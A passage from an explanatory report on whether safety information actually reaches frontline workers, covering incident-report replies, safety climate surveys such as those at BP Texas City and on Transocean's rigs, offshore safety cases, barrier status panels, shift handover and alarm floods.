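Suppose a hospital has 100 falls a year and staff report 30 of them. The hospital then starts answering reports properly and replaces the chairs. Falls drop to 60, and staff now report half of them. The hospital still receives 30 reports, so anyone looking only at the count would conclude that the replies had achieved nothing, even though patients are safer and staff are much more willing to report.

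A proper test would need a separate count of incidents, for example from patients' records, and ideally the hospital would choose at random which wards got replies first. None of the studies above did this. Missing replies probably put some workers off reporting, because many workers in different countries say so and the correlation is in the expected direction. But this evidence is not enough to estimate how many more reports a hospital would get by answering them.

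### Whether hospitals should want more reports

The case for replies often rests on the assumption that more reports are better. England's National Patient Safety Agency took this view in its guidance (NPSA, 2009). It described consistently high reporting as a mark of high-reliability organisations, and said that research linked such reporting to other signs of a strong safety culture.

In *The problem with incident reporting*, safety researcher Carl Macrae argued that health care had spent 15 years building online forms, categories and databases, with the result that "we collect too much and do too little". He argued that people learn from an incident when they look into it together, work out why it happened and change something. A database can support this work but can't replace it. He therefore wanted hospitals to put their effort into investigation and improvement instead of gathering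 more data.

The results from Howell and colleagues give him some support. They found no significant association between a trust's overall reporting rate and the standard NHS measure of hospital mortality, so a hospital shouldn't treat a rising number of reports as evidence that it is getting safer. Reporting may still be useful, since mortality depends on many other things. The Swedish managers' experience also supports him, because a campaign for more reports would have left them with even more to answer.

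But hospitals do miss a lot of harm, as the US inspector general found, and nobody can investigate an incident they don't know about. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a letter responding to Macrae, followed an analysis of more than 50,000 reports from primary care. It agrees that simply aiming for more reports is the wrong answer to under-reporting, but says there is a case for seeking reports from particular professions or specialties.

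This seems right, because the value of another report depends on what the hospital already knows. A first report of a new kind of drug error could be very useful. But another doctor in the South African study said that patients sometimes fell because a bed was broken, and the hospital had no budget for a new one. Managers would learn nothing from one more report about that bed. If they replied that they could not replace it this year, though, staff would at least know to use a different bed for patients who are likely to fall.

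## Safety survey results returned to the workforce

A safety climate survey, which many companies call a safety culture survey, is a questionnaire about how much priority workers think safety gets where they work. Incident reports come only from workers who notice something and decide to write it down. The employer puts the same survey questions to everyone, so the survey also collects the views of workers who have never filed a report.

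### From the questionnaire to a report

In safety surveys, workers usually mark how far they agree with each statement in a list. The Safety Climate Tool, a questionnaire from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), includes the statement that some procedures "are only there to protect management's back". In a sample report by HSE (2022), 64.9% of respondents agreed.

An analyst then turns the answers into scores, commonly from 1 to 5, and reverses the scale for negative statements so that a higher score is always better. The analyst averages the scores for statements on the same topic, such as trust or near-miss reporting, and compares the average with those of other organisations. For example, HSE's *SCT Industry Sector Benchmarking Report* (2021) covers 1,267 respondents at four chemical producers. On one topic the scores ranged from 3.06 to 3.71, with a mean of 3.29.

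Neutral answers pull an average towards the middle without showing what people think, a problem that also made the NHS Staff Survey hard to interpret. In the sample report, 39.8% of respondents were neutral on whether accident investigations are mainly about finding someone to blame. They may never have seen an investigation, or they may not have trusted the survey enough to give an opinion. HSE advises companies to explore such answers further.

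Finally, the analyst breaks the results down by site, department or team and sends management a report. HSE tells companies in its planning guidance that the results generally don't surprise managers, who know their problems but want objective information to help fix them. The company can also return the results to the workers who answered, but it doesn't have to.

Payne and He (2021), in *Survey Benchmarks Safety Culture Surveys*, asked representatives of 41 companies, mostly in oil, gas and chemicals, about safety culture surveys. Thirty of the companies had run one. Twelve said the results of the latest survey went to all employees, and eight said the results went only to management.

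These figures probably make companies look more open than they are. The researchers invited more than 4,000 people on a process safety centre's mailing list to take part in late 2015, and only 172 responded, so companies that take surveys seriously are likely to be over-represented. The answers also came from the companies that sent the results and, as with Transocean's advisory of 5 April, sending the results to everyone doesn't mean that anyone read them.

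Contractors are even less likely to be included. Seventeen of the companies said that operations staff had completed the survey, but only six said that contractors had. Respondents also estimated that about half the survey questions concerned personal safety, such as avoiding falls, and about a quarter concerned process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions). Even a crew that read every result could therefore learn little about the accidents most likely to kill many people at once.

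### Averages and small crews

A site's average can look healthy while one crew is in serious trouble. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Replies | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five day crews together | 90 | 4.00 |
| Night maintenance crew | 10 | 2.20 |
| Whole site | 100 | 3.82 |

The site average is (90 × 4.00 + 10 × 2.20) / 100, or 3.82. If the industry average is 3.7, managers will see that the site is above average and may have no reason to look further. The night crew will receive a result that doesn't match its experience.

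Reporting each crew's results separately would solve this, but it could reveal how individuals answered. If all ten members of a crew disagree that their supervisor puts safety first, the supervisor knows how each of them answered, even without names. Survey organisers therefore often set a minimum group size and withhold results for smaller groups.

Suppose the minimum is ten and only seven of the night crew reply. Their result disappears from the report and survives only as part of the site average, which is now 3.87. Even this may not protect them. If the report gives the number of replies and the averages for the other crews, anyone can work out the missing score:

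(97 × 3.87 − 90 × 4.00) / 7 = 2.20

To prevent this, the organisers have to withhold a second crew's result or merge the night crew with a larger one. Either way, the workers with the most serious problem get no local result. A very small group's average is also unreliable. In a group of seven, one person changing an answer from 4 to 1 would lower the average by 0.43.

Managers can avoid some of this by talking to the crew. Step Change in Safety, a member-led safety organisation for the UK offshore oil and gas industry, reports that in a 2011 pilot of a workforce engagement survey, offshore sites took the results back to the workers and asked whether these matched what people thought of the site. Step Change recommends treating this step as compulsory. A night crew shown an average of 3.87 could say straight away that it was wrong for them, but they would have to say so openly, which an anonymous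 survey is supposed to spare them.

### The Telos survey at Texas City

In late 2004 the manager of BP's Texas City refinery brought in the Telos Group, a consultancy, to find out the "brutal facts" about safety there. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors and members of the leadership team. They issued their report in January 2005. On 23 March a fatal explosion at the refinery also injured more than 170 people.

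The consultants found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" in the employees' answers, and said they had never seen such intense worry among the people "closest to the valve". Workers thought that managers cared too much about seat belts and too little about disasters. Many said that dangerous conditions they had pointed out were left in place because the unit could not be shut down at the time. ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* reports that when employees ranked what mattered to management, "making money" came first and "people" last.

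These results reached senior managers quickly. The refinery's leadership team reviewed the report and accepted its findings. In February, managers presented the main points to two BP vice-presidents, including concerns about the refinery's condition, budget cuts and poor training. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager summarised the results for all plant supervisors. He called the evidence "strong and clear" and accepted responsibility. But he also told them that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had just made record profits.

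It is not clear whether operators saw the results before the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board traced the results as far as the supervisors, and its account of the survey doesn't mention anyone passing them on to crews. Some supervisors may have told their crews during those six days. BP published the report only after the explosion.

Operators already knew how worried they were, but from the results they could have learned that hundreds of colleagues had been asked the same questions, that the worry was widespread, and that the refinery's manager accepted it was justified. Knowing this might have made it easier for someone to object to an unsafe job. Operators wouldn't have learned which instrument was faulty, because a survey measures opinions about the plant rather than the condition of its equipment.

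Getting the results to management was not enough either. BP's refining executives had been told what workers at Texas City feared, and they considered intervening further. They decided against it because injury rates had improved, but those rates mostly count different kinds of accident from the ones workers feared.

### Lloyd's Register on Transocean's rigs

Transocean also commissioned a review of its safety culture shortly before a disaster. The news outlet Energy Voice, drawing on the *New York Times*, reports that the risk-management company Lloyd's Register examined Transocean's Houston headquarters and four rigs, including the Deepwater Horizon. Lloyd's Register later said that Transocean had commissioned its reports in November 2009 and March 2010 to understand its safety culture and check the rig's equipment. The work therefore seems to have begun before the near miss on Sedco 711.

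Two inspectors were on the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March 2010 and spoke to at least 40 Transocean workers in interviews and focus groups, according to Parker Waichman, a law firm that also relayed the newspaper's account. Across the four rigs, nearly 40% of those interviewed said the company typically investigated problems only to assign blame, and 43% feared reprisals for reporting problems.

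About 54% of those interviewed on the Deepwater Horizon feared reprisals, a higher share than the average across the four rigs. If each rig had supplied the same number of workers, the other three would have averaged about 39%. But only about 40 people were interviewed on the Deepwater Horizon, so the difference amounts to a handful of workers.

Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) quotes the report as also finding that "almost everyone" felt able to raise safety concerns, and expected action if the problem was within the rig's immediate control. The two findings are hard to reconcile. Perhaps workers trusted the managers on the rig but not those onshore, or were more guarded in a focus group than in private. A crew that saw only the reassuring finding would have got a very different picture from one that also saw the 54% figure.

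Transocean, as the client, was entitled to the findings, but it isn't clear whether the crew saw them before the blowout on 20 April. After the accident, Lloyd's Register called the reports confidential, but that doesn't rule out an earlier briefing on the rig. The blowout came only five weeks after the interviews ended, and many companies take longer than that to return survey results even when they intend to share them.

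Both surveys are good evidence that workers will tell an outsider about serious problems when asked. They do not show that poor results predict disasters, since both are well known only because an accident followed.

### The UK offshore workforce in 2024

Step Change in Safety ran a much broader survey in 2024, this time on process safety. It received answers from 1,949 people in 90 organisations, according to Energy Voice (2024). The survey was open for nine weeks to staff and contractors, offshore and onshore. It included site managers as well as the workers who report to them (Platform Magazine, *Process Safety Workforce Survey officially launched to energy industry*, 2024), so the results don't describe frontline workers alone.

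Fewer than half of respondents knew how their organisation compared with others on major accident hazard information, according to a later article in Energy Voice (2024). Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce's *White paper now available following largest ever process safety workforce survey* presents the same result as a sign that companies still don't share enough of this information. Neither summary gives the exact percentage or question, so it is unclear whether respondents didn't know how their company compared on the number of leaks or on how well it shared information about them.

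The way Step Change reports its surveys may help explain the result. Each member company gets a report on its own answers, while the public, industry-wide report keeps companies anonymous. A technician who wants to compare his employer with the industry therefore needs someone in management to show him the company's own report.

The other results were better. Almost all respondents said they were comfortable reporting hazards and stopping a job when necessary. Step Change sent the survey link to its members, so people who felt less comfortable may have been less likely to take part.

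A separate Step Change survey in 2023 questioned more than 450 senior leaders. They said leaders engaged with people on site and shared their own experience of process safety more often than the workforce said they did. This difference fits poorly with HSE's claim that survey results generally do not surprise managers. Managers may know that the pumps are old but not how rarely workers see managers on the platform.

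### Whether follow-up improves later scores

After a survey, a manager can meet with the team to discuss the results and agree on what to change. *Following Up on Employee Surveys* (Huebner and Zacher, 2021) reviewed 53 publications on this kind of follow-up, dating back to 1952. Most found some improvement afterwards, for example in morale or ratings of supervisors, but the results were mixed. The surveys mostly asked about working life in general, such as workload and leadership, rather than safety.

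Björklund and colleagues (2007) compared groups that got no feedback on their survey results, groups that got feedback only, and groups that got feedback and made action plans. In the groups with action plans, ratings of leadership and commitment to the organisation improved, but ratings of job demands and control over work did not. Sick leave didn't fall in any of the groups.

According to Huebner and Zacher, Church and Oliver (2006) found that groups that said their survey had led to action had 50% lower accident rates than other groups and lost 48% fewer days to accidents. But these groups may have been better managed and had fewer accidents anyway, as with the NHS trusts that gave more feedback.

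Long studies can also leave cause and effect unclear. In *Without Effort there can be no Change*, Church, Golay and colleagues (2012) followed 11 years of surveys at a multinational consumer products company. Employees who said that their results had been shared and acted on gave consistently better ratings on every question. But contented employees may be more inclined to believe that management has acted. Although 11 years of data make a chance result unlikely, they don't rule out this explanation.

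Eklöf and Hagberg (2006) randomly assigned groups of Swedish computer workers to receive survey feedback in different ways. Feedback had no effect on symptoms such as eye discomfort or aching shoulders. Support from others at work improved, but only where the researchers gave the feedback to supervisors alone, which suggests that telling everybody is not always best. In an office, the supervisor may be the person who can change things, so the result may not carry over to a rig, where an operator can stop a dangerous job himself.

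Many of the other studies only compared scores before and after the follow-up, which is much weaker evidence. If a company helps the crews with the worst scores, some will improve the next time just because they answered the first survey in an unusually bad month. Scores can also fall at a site that has become safer, because a good meeting may convince workers that it is safe to be honest and lead them to give harsher answers the following year.

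Huebner and Zacher list further problems with this research. Few studies reported how large the effects were, and some companies were restructuring during the study period. Studies that find no effect are less likely to get published. Organisations that agree to take part probably have more time, money and goodwill than most. About 90% of the publications came out before 2010.

Following up on survey results can probably improve some later scores, especially when it leads to action, but the effect could easily be small. The evidence here is not enough to conclude that returning safety results to crews prevents accidents.

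It is also unclear whether the crews that most need follow-up get it. Born and Mathieu (1996) found that managers with poor leadership ratings were less likely to use the feedback with their teams. A company that returns all results through line managers might therefore believe it has told everyone, while the crew with the worst supervisor hears nothing. Managers can also leave staff uninformed because they are busy. Managers of neonatal intensive care units told Baker and colleagues (2003) that daily pressures made it hard to share the results with all their staff.

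Training managers to give feedback might help. Dodd and Pesci (1977) found that managers with this training made more practical and timely plans than those without it. A company could also ask safety representatives to present the results, so that a crew doesn't depend on its supervisor for them. At Cosalt, an offshore supplier in Step Change's 2011 pilot, safety representatives volunteered to ask workers the reasons for their answers to a question about involvement. Workers there later planned and carried out a workshop redesign to reduce manual handling. Step Change wrote this account to promote its own survey, so it is better evidence that the approach is feasible than that it usually works.

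### Asking without replying

Many people who run surveys believe that asking for opinions and then doing nothing is worse than not asking. Gallup warns that if employers don't act on the results, engagement will probably fall and more staff will leave. It also reports that only 8% of employees strongly agree that their organisation acts on surveys, though this leaves out everyone who merely agreed. Gallup sells employee surveys and has an obvious interest in selling help with follow-up.

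Some independent evidence supports a milder version of this claim. Huebner and Zacher cite research suggesting that how a company handles one survey may affect whether employees find the next one useful and intend to take part. In the 11-year study by Church and colleagues, frontline managers were more dissatisfied than executives or professional staff when nobody acted on the results. Step Change also describes not hearing what will happen with the results as a common frustration. None of this shows how much response rates fall when a company stays silent, and employees who intend to skip a survey may still take it.

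A high response rate could be a poor guide to whether the answers are useful. The companies Payne and He studied reported an average response rate of 73%, but workers may fill in a form because a supervisor is standing nearby. If they have lost trust in the survey, they might tick the middle box for every question.

Counts of workers who saw their results are even harder to find. Payne and He counted the companies that said they had shared results, but not how many operators read them. A company could get a rough figure by asking workers in its next survey whether they saw the previous results and what changed because of them. It could check the answers by also asking about a change it never made, much as the King County researchers asked about a made-up topic.

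## Information about the condition of the plant

An operator about to open a valve needs to know whether the equipment around it works, which a survey of operators' worries about the refinery can't show. On an oil platform, this information arrives on very different timescales. The platform's safety case may go three years between full revisions. A display of faulty safety equipment changes from day to day, and each crew briefs the next at shift change. Control room operators may have only seconds to respond to an alarm.

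### Safety cases

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and his recommendations resulted in a 1992 law that requires every offshore installation in British waters to have a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate. The company must show that it manages safety adequately and that it has reduced the risk of a major accident as far as is reasonably practicable, or has plans to do so. From the end of November 1995, nobody could legally run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted its safety case.

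HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) included a survey of the offshore workforce by researchers at Aberdeen University. For about two weeks in early 1995 they gave questionnaires to workers waiting to fly out from ten heliports, and cabin staff handed out more on flights to Shetland. The researchers got 1,102 back. The sample included caterers, who don't operate or maintain the plant and who knew less about safety cases than anyone else surveyed.

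More than 90% of respondents recognised a correct definition of a safety case. But almost a quarter believed that safety cases were instructions from HSE to improve safety, and over 20% believed that HSE wrote them. These shares add up to well over 100%, so at least one respondent in ten must have accepted both the right definition and a wrong one. Recognising a correct definition is therefore weak evidence that a worker understood what a safety case was for.

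Just under three-quarters of the sample had received information about the regulations, mostly from management. Most of them were satisfied with the amount, but more than a quarter of the whole sample wanted more, especially summaries and information about their own worksite. Few workers had helped prepare a safety case or commented on one.

The results don't show how many ordinary workers had read the safety case for their own platform. They give a little more detail about safety representatives, the workers whom companies must consult on safety cases and supply with a summary. Few representatives regularly used their rights over the safety case for anything beyond reading it. About a third felt inadequately informed, and slightly more thought the workers they represented were inadequately informed. Representatives were also less likely than other workers to know that management had to consult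 them, which the researchers found hard to explain. These figures are rough because only 52 of those who answered the extra questions had served as representatives since work on safety cases began.

When asked about the rule that every installation must have an accepted safety case, 72% of workers said it made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. Workers can have this confidence without opening the document. The confidence may be justified if HSE has checked the case properly, but a technician can't learn from it what to do differently.

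The researchers also interviewed 78 managers, mostly from oil and drilling companies. Many companies had struggled to get workers to understand and take part in the safety case because the risk calculations were so technical. A typical result is the potential loss of life, which is the number of deaths a company should expect per year on average:

potential loss of life = sum of (frequency of each accident × deaths it would cause)

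Suppose a platform is expected to have a gas fire that kills 30 people once in 2,000 years, and a blowout that kills 50 once in 10,000 years. The potential loss of life is 30/2,000 + 50/10,000, or 0.02 deaths a year. An engineer can use this figure to compare a new fire wall with a better lifeboat, but it doesn't show a technician which valves are currently a concern.

Some managers doubted these totals, or found it hard to accept results that conflicted with their own experience. Most companies had also hired outside contractors to do the calculations, so there might be nobody on the platform who could explain them. Managers described a wider problem of turning a complex, bureaucratic document into something useful to workers at all levels. The workers' requests for summaries and local information suggest they saw the same problem.

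*Optimising hazard management by workforce engagement and supervision*, a later report funded by HSE, proposes involving workers in writing the safety case. Workers would first learn more about major hazards, then use their daily experience to suggest realistic improvements. This could help because people are more likely to understand an argument they helped to write. However, only some workers can take part, and everyone who joins the crew later will still have to read the result.

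A safety case can also protect workers who have never read it, if it leads to physical changes to the plant. Nineteen companies in the 1995 evaluation reported £971 million of actual and planned spending between 1992 and 1995 on measures that followed from the Cullen inquiry and the regulations. About £780 million of this was for physical changes, such as gas detectors and refuges where a crew can shelter from a fire. Preparing the safety cases accounted for £135 million, and extra safety training for £10 million, about 1% of the total.

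HSE looked at 13 installations whose safety cases gave enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths across all 13 fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three older platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. These figures are predictions from the companies' own safety cases, not counts of deaths, and HSE thought other changes in the industry had probably contributed too. Still, they make it plausible that most of the early benefit came from changing the platforms, much as hospitals protected patients by removing potassium chloride from the wards.

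Physical changes don't remove the need to inform workers. A gas detector can fail, or someone can switch it off during maintenance, and the safety case will still describe it as working.

### Barrier status panels

A barrier is a piece of equipment or a procedure meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm, such as a valve that cuts off the gas supply to a fire. *§ 5 Barriers*, a rule from Norway's offshore safety regulator Havtil (formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority), requires personnel to know which barriers exist, what they are for, how well they have to perform, and which ones are impaired or not working. Emailing a crew a list of faulty valves would presumably not meet this requirement if the crew never opened it.

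Several companies in Norwegian waters have responded by building barrier status panels, although the rules don't explicitly require them. A barrier status panel is a screen that shows which safety equipment is currently faulty. Hauge and Øien (2016), in *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, describe the one on Goliat, a floating production vessel. It automatically collects five kinds of signal about each piece of safety equipment:

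- an alarm from monitoring equipment that suggests a fault
- a fault alarm from the platform's safety and automation system
- a signal that somebody has blocked or overridden the equipment
- an unfinished or overdue repair with high or medium priority
- a late test or late routine maintenance, which makes it less certain that the equipment works

Suppose a technician finds that a shutdown valve closes too slowly and orders an urgent repair in the maintenance system. The order turns the valve yellow or red on the panel and changes the colour of the safety function that the valve supports, such as cutting off the gas. A supervisor planning to allow welding nearby can then see the problem and postpone the job without reading the technician's report.

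The panel only works if the technician enters the fault. Hauge and Øien point out that the panel's information can't be better than the data it collects, and that engineers have to update the panel whenever they modify the plant. If the technician doesn't report a faulty valve, the panel still shows it as green. That is worse than having no panel if it leads the supervisor to stop asking about the valve's condition.

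Even a complete record can't guarantee that green equipment works. Hauge and Øien give the example of a valve that must have less than a 1 in 200 chance of failing to open. One successful test is very weak evidence that it meets this standard. If tests are independent, it would take about 600 successes in a row to be 95% confident that it does. A company therefore has to combine results from many similar valves over a long time. Even then, a valve that worked last month may have failed since.

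The panel also has to combine the colours of many pieces of equipment into one. A simple rule gives the whole function the worst colour of any part. Suppose a function depends on 40 parts, and each has an independent 2% chance of being yellow or red at any moment. Every part will be green only 45% of the time (0.98^40), so the function will be yellow or red the other 55%. With 200 parts, that rises to 98%, and a supervisor who almost always sees yellow or red will learn very little from the colour.

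Hauge and Øien describe how the number of failed parts can fall while the risk rises, if technicians repair many minor faults but a few critical parts fail. For example, suppose twelve minor parts are faulty in July. In October only three are, but so is one critical part that matters as much as twenty minor ones. The count has fallen from 12 to 4, but the total weighted by importance has risen from 12 to 23.

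One answer is to weight each fault by its effect on the overall risk. Hauge and Øien describe a simplified model that does this, the risk barometer, but say a complete model would be very hard to build, partly because human activity is hard to represent. Weighting can also make the display harder for a worker to check. A technician can walk to a valve shown in red and see what is wrong with it, but can't easily judge whether a displayed 10% rise in risk is correct.

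Some barriers depend on people. If a platform needs someone to warn a ship on a collision course, that barrier is weaker when the person is off sick or has missed the last drill. Goliat's panel covered only equipment at first, with plans to add people and procedures later. Havtil (2017) said that some companies had included the human role in their barriers only to a limited extent. A panel that leaves people out could be entirely green while the crew is short of the people who would respond to an emergency.

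Hauge and Øien don't measure how often crews use these panels or whether the panels prevent accidents. Their guidance draws on Goliat and was written with help from its operator, Eni Norge, so it is better evidence of how the panels work than of how useful they are. They warn that if nobody acts promptly on users' complaints about a panel, users will soon distrust it and may avoid it.

Audits in Norway suggest that the oil company Statoil lacked some of the information a good panel needs. OE Digital's *Statoil handed Heimdal safety orders* reports that the regulator gave Statoil notice of an order to make sure it identified weakened or broken barriers on its Heimdal platform. The audit also found deficiencies in equipment labelling. A red symbol on a screen is less useful if the worker can't find the right valve. Energy Voice reports that an audit of Kvitebjørn, another Statoil field, listed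 knowledge of how barriers perform as a point for improvement. Both reports concern what Statoil knew about its barriers, so they can't show whether a panel would have helped.

The rule also requires an understanding that a colour can't provide. Havtil's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2013) says the people involved must understand why a barrier exists and how well it needs to perform. Otherwise a worker may see that a valve is red without knowing which jobs have become unsafe. In *How to reduce the risk of errors when handling maritime incidents*, Havtil describes a more practical and comprehensible approach, with a model for training operational personnel in their role in each barrier. This suggests the regulator wasn't satisfied with how well workers understood the existing one.

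### Shift handover

When a control panel doesn't show unfinished work, the next crew may depend on someone telling them about it. On the evening of the Piper Alpha disaster, the night shift tried to start a pump that was out of service for maintenance. They didn't know that other workers had removed a relief valve from the pump's pipework earlier that day. The public inquiry concluded that the first leak probably came from where the valve had been.

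The information the night shift needed was only hours old and concerned their own platform, and somebody on the day shift knew it. The lessons of the near miss on Sedco 711, by contrast, had to get from the North Sea to the Gulf of Mexico. The message the night shift didn't get was also short, and a worker wouldn't need to understand a risk calculation to know not to start a pump with a valve missing.

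A message can easily get lost if crews pass it on only by word of mouth. Suppose a repair takes ten days and the crew changes every twelve hours, so there are 20 handovers. If each crew has a 95% chance of passing the message on, and nobody recovers it once it is lost, the chance that it reaches the last crew is 0.95^20, or 36%. Raising the chance at each handover to 99% would increase this to 82%. A written log avoids the problem because every crew can read the original entry, even if the previous crew forgot to mention it. But somebody still has to open the log and find the important entry, which may be among many routine ones.

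Hauge and Øien describe a ConocoPhillips system called iSee, which shows impaired barriers on a drawing of each area, along with current and planned work permits (documents that authorise particular jobs). If such a system included a job on a pump, an operator about to start the pump could see that there was an open permit for work on it. This is more useful than a separate list of permits, provided that the permit is on the system and the operator checks the right area before starting the pump.

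Even when no equipment is missing, workers can also fail to pass on what they know about a barrier. The risky cement job at Macondo is an example. Drilling fluid had leaked into the surrounding rock. The crew had installed six centralizers, which keep the steel casing in the middle of the hole, although an engineer's calculations had called for more. The crew had also pumped a small volume of cement at a slow rate. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, BP seems not to have told even its own staff on the rig about many of these problems, in particular Bob Kaluza, a supervisor on his first tour there.

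The National Commission thought the people running the negative pressure test might have been more willing to believe the well was leaking if they had better understood these problems. This is compatible with the Chief Counsel's doubts about a warning given after the test, when the crew would have had to reverse a decision they had already made.

A supervisor arriving on a rig needs to know which barriers are in doubt before relying on them. A document left in a shared folder may be read too late, even if the supervisor intends to read it. The handover also needs to include the reasons a conclusion such as "the cement is in place" might be wrong.

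### Alarms

An alarm can signal a fault without anyone having to remember to mention it, but an operator still has to notice the alarm, work out what has gone wrong and decide what to do. An alarm flood happens when alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them.

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires damaged Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens didn't give operators the overview of the process they needed, and too many alarms made their response less effective.

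To see how quickly a flood can overwhelm an operator, suppose that alarms arrive at 10 a minute and the operator needs 30 seconds to understand and deal with each one. The operator can handle 2 a minute. The number waiting is

alarms waiting = (alarms arriving per minute − alarms handled per minute) × minutes

If ten alarms arrive each minute and the operator can deal with two, 80 are waiting after ten minutes. All 100 alarms have reached the control room, but only the 20 that the operator has dealt with have had any effect. If the operator takes them in order, an important alarm that arrives five minutes into the flood will wait about 20 minutes.

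Operators don't have to take alarms in order, because engineers can mark some as urgent. But this helps only if they mark few enough. These illustrative figures use the same operator and the same flood, with urgent alarms spread evenly over the ten minutes:

| Share of alarms marked urgent | Urgent alarms per minute | Urgent alarms waiting after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 80 |
| Half | 5 | 30 |
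| One in ten | 1 | 0 |

An engineer who adds an alarm has a reason to label it urgent, since nobody wants to be responsible for an important alarm that the operator ignored. If every engineer does this, the label becomes useless, so somebody has to set priorities for the whole control room.

A control room with a low average alarm rate may still be unable to cope with an emergency. If 144 alarms arrive in a day, the average is one every ten minutes, but 100 of them could have arrived in the ten minutes after a pump failed, when the operator most needed to understand what was happening. A company should measure the rate over short periods, especially during shutdowns and equipment failures.

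Engineers can also suppress some alarms. If an operator stops a pump on purpose, for example, a separate alarm for the loss of flow is unnecessary. However, engineers have to predict when an alarm will be redundant. An alarm they suppress for an ordinary shutdown might be the only sign of a leak during an unusual one, so reducing the number of alarms can make a plant less safe if nobody checks what each one is for.

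The best-known guidance on alarm systems is EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes operator overload as a frequent factor in industrial disasters and lists the subjects a company needs guidance on, including priorities, suppression and how much an operator can handle. EEMUA is promoting its own guide, but HSE endorsed the third edition as sensible and proportionate advice. An Institution of Chemical Engineers presentation (IChemE, 2021) distinguishes this guidance from IEC 62682, an international standard that sets requirements for alarm systems.

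Better alarms might not have prevented the Milford Haven explosion. HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. Fewer alarms could have given the operators more time to notice that other readings contradicted the display, which showed a closed valve as open, but they would still have needed a screen that showed those readings together.

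### The displays on the Deepwater Horizon

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had the information they needed on their screens, but the system didn't do enough to draw their attention to it. The driller and the technician monitoring the well data sat in front of these screens for 12 hours at a time.

At about 9:08 p.m. on the day of the blowout, the crew stopped the pumps for a test. The pressure in the drill pipe then rose, although the pumps were off. The National Commission called this a clear signal that something was happening in the well, and thought the crew should at least have investigated. It said the industry could no longer rely on the right person looking at the right data at the right time while also doing other work. It saw no apparent reason why the displays couldn't include more sophisticated alarms to alert the crew to such readings automatically.

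An alarm for rising pressure with the pumps off could have helped at 9:08, because the crew seem to have missed or misinterpreted the rise. It would probably have made less difference at about 9:30, when they were already discussing the odd pressure reading. By then they needed a rule requiring them to check whether the well was flowing and to close it if it was.

An alarm comparing the fluid going in with the fluid coming out would have been less reliable that night, because the returning fluid was bypassing the pits and at least one flow meter. The National Commission pointed out that the crew could have sent the seawater through the pits first. Software could at least have warned the crew that they had lost the measurement.

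New alarms can also add to the problem at Milford Haven. Suppose a well starts to leak in one shift out of 1,000, and an alarm detects 99% of leaks but also sounds by mistake in 5% of the other shifts. In 100,000 shifts, the alarm will detect 99 of the 100 leaks and sound by mistake in 4,995 shifts. Only 99 of the 5,094 shifts with an alarm, or about 2%, will have a leak. A crew could reasonably come to expect the next alarm to be false, although ignoring it could kill them.

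The alarm is still useful. The chance of a leak is 0.1% before it sounds and about 20 times as high afterwards, which is easily enough to justify stopping the pumps for a few minutes to check the well. BP had asked its crews in March to accept some false alarms for this reason. Crews will find it easier to accept them if the check is quick and nobody criticises them for the delay.

A document such as a safety case probably loses most of its readers at the fourth of the six steps, opening it, though the 1995 survey didn't measure this directly. A shorter version about the worker's own worksite would help, as would time during the shift to read it. Nobody has to open an alarm, so it is more likely to fail at the fifth step, when the operator has to understand it while other alarms keep arriving. Sending more information would then make things worse. If the safety case and the alarm system both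 describe the same faulty valve, the company may have to explain the fault at greater length in a briefing before the shift and show much less about it in the control room during an emergency.

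## Organisational reasons why reports go unread

Operators may learn very little from safety reports even when a company gives them an hour a week to read them. The reports may be written for a regulator, or a lawyer may have removed the useful details. The operators may also work for a contractor that never receives the reports. More reading time solves none of these problems, and the right solution depends on which one the company has.

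Much of the recent evidence comes from construction. For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the Australian construction industry, which had 9% of the country's workers and 23% of its workplace deaths in 2023. They spoke to contractors, clients, regulators, unions, an employers' association and a consultant. Few if any were frontline workers, so the study mostly shows how the people who write, demand or check safety paperwork see it. Construction and safety organisations funded the study.

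### Reports written for regulators and boards

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes activities whose main purpose is to manage safety ("safety work") from the prevention of injury ("the safety of work"). Filling in a risk assessment is safety work, and it also contributes to the safety of work if it leads someone to put up a guard rail.

Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance. A company can rarely prove that it prevented an accident, but it can easily show that it completed 40 audits, so evidence of activity takes the place of evidence that people are safer. They still see a use for this activity, because a company that couldn't convince outsiders it was doing enough might not be allowed to operate. On this view, a report can do everything its authors needed even if no operator reads it.

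This is a theory about what safety work is for, and it doesn't measure who reads what. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019), which studied safety staff at work, gives it some support. The staff concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety and social activities, and struggled to get physical conditions changed. They often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve.

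Contractors described the sources of this pressure in interviews with Lim and colleagues. One had nine audits in 20 days. Another kept rewriting its safety system to suit four or five external auditors a year, who each had different views about what it should contain. A third said it could spend a week or two putting together management plans that people might not look at again for three or four months.

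Regulation can also contribute to reports going unread. Under goal-based rules, a company decides how to control its own hazards, and inspectors check that it has a system for doing so. The British safety case works roughly this way, so companies write it first for the inspector who has to accept it.

### Too many documents

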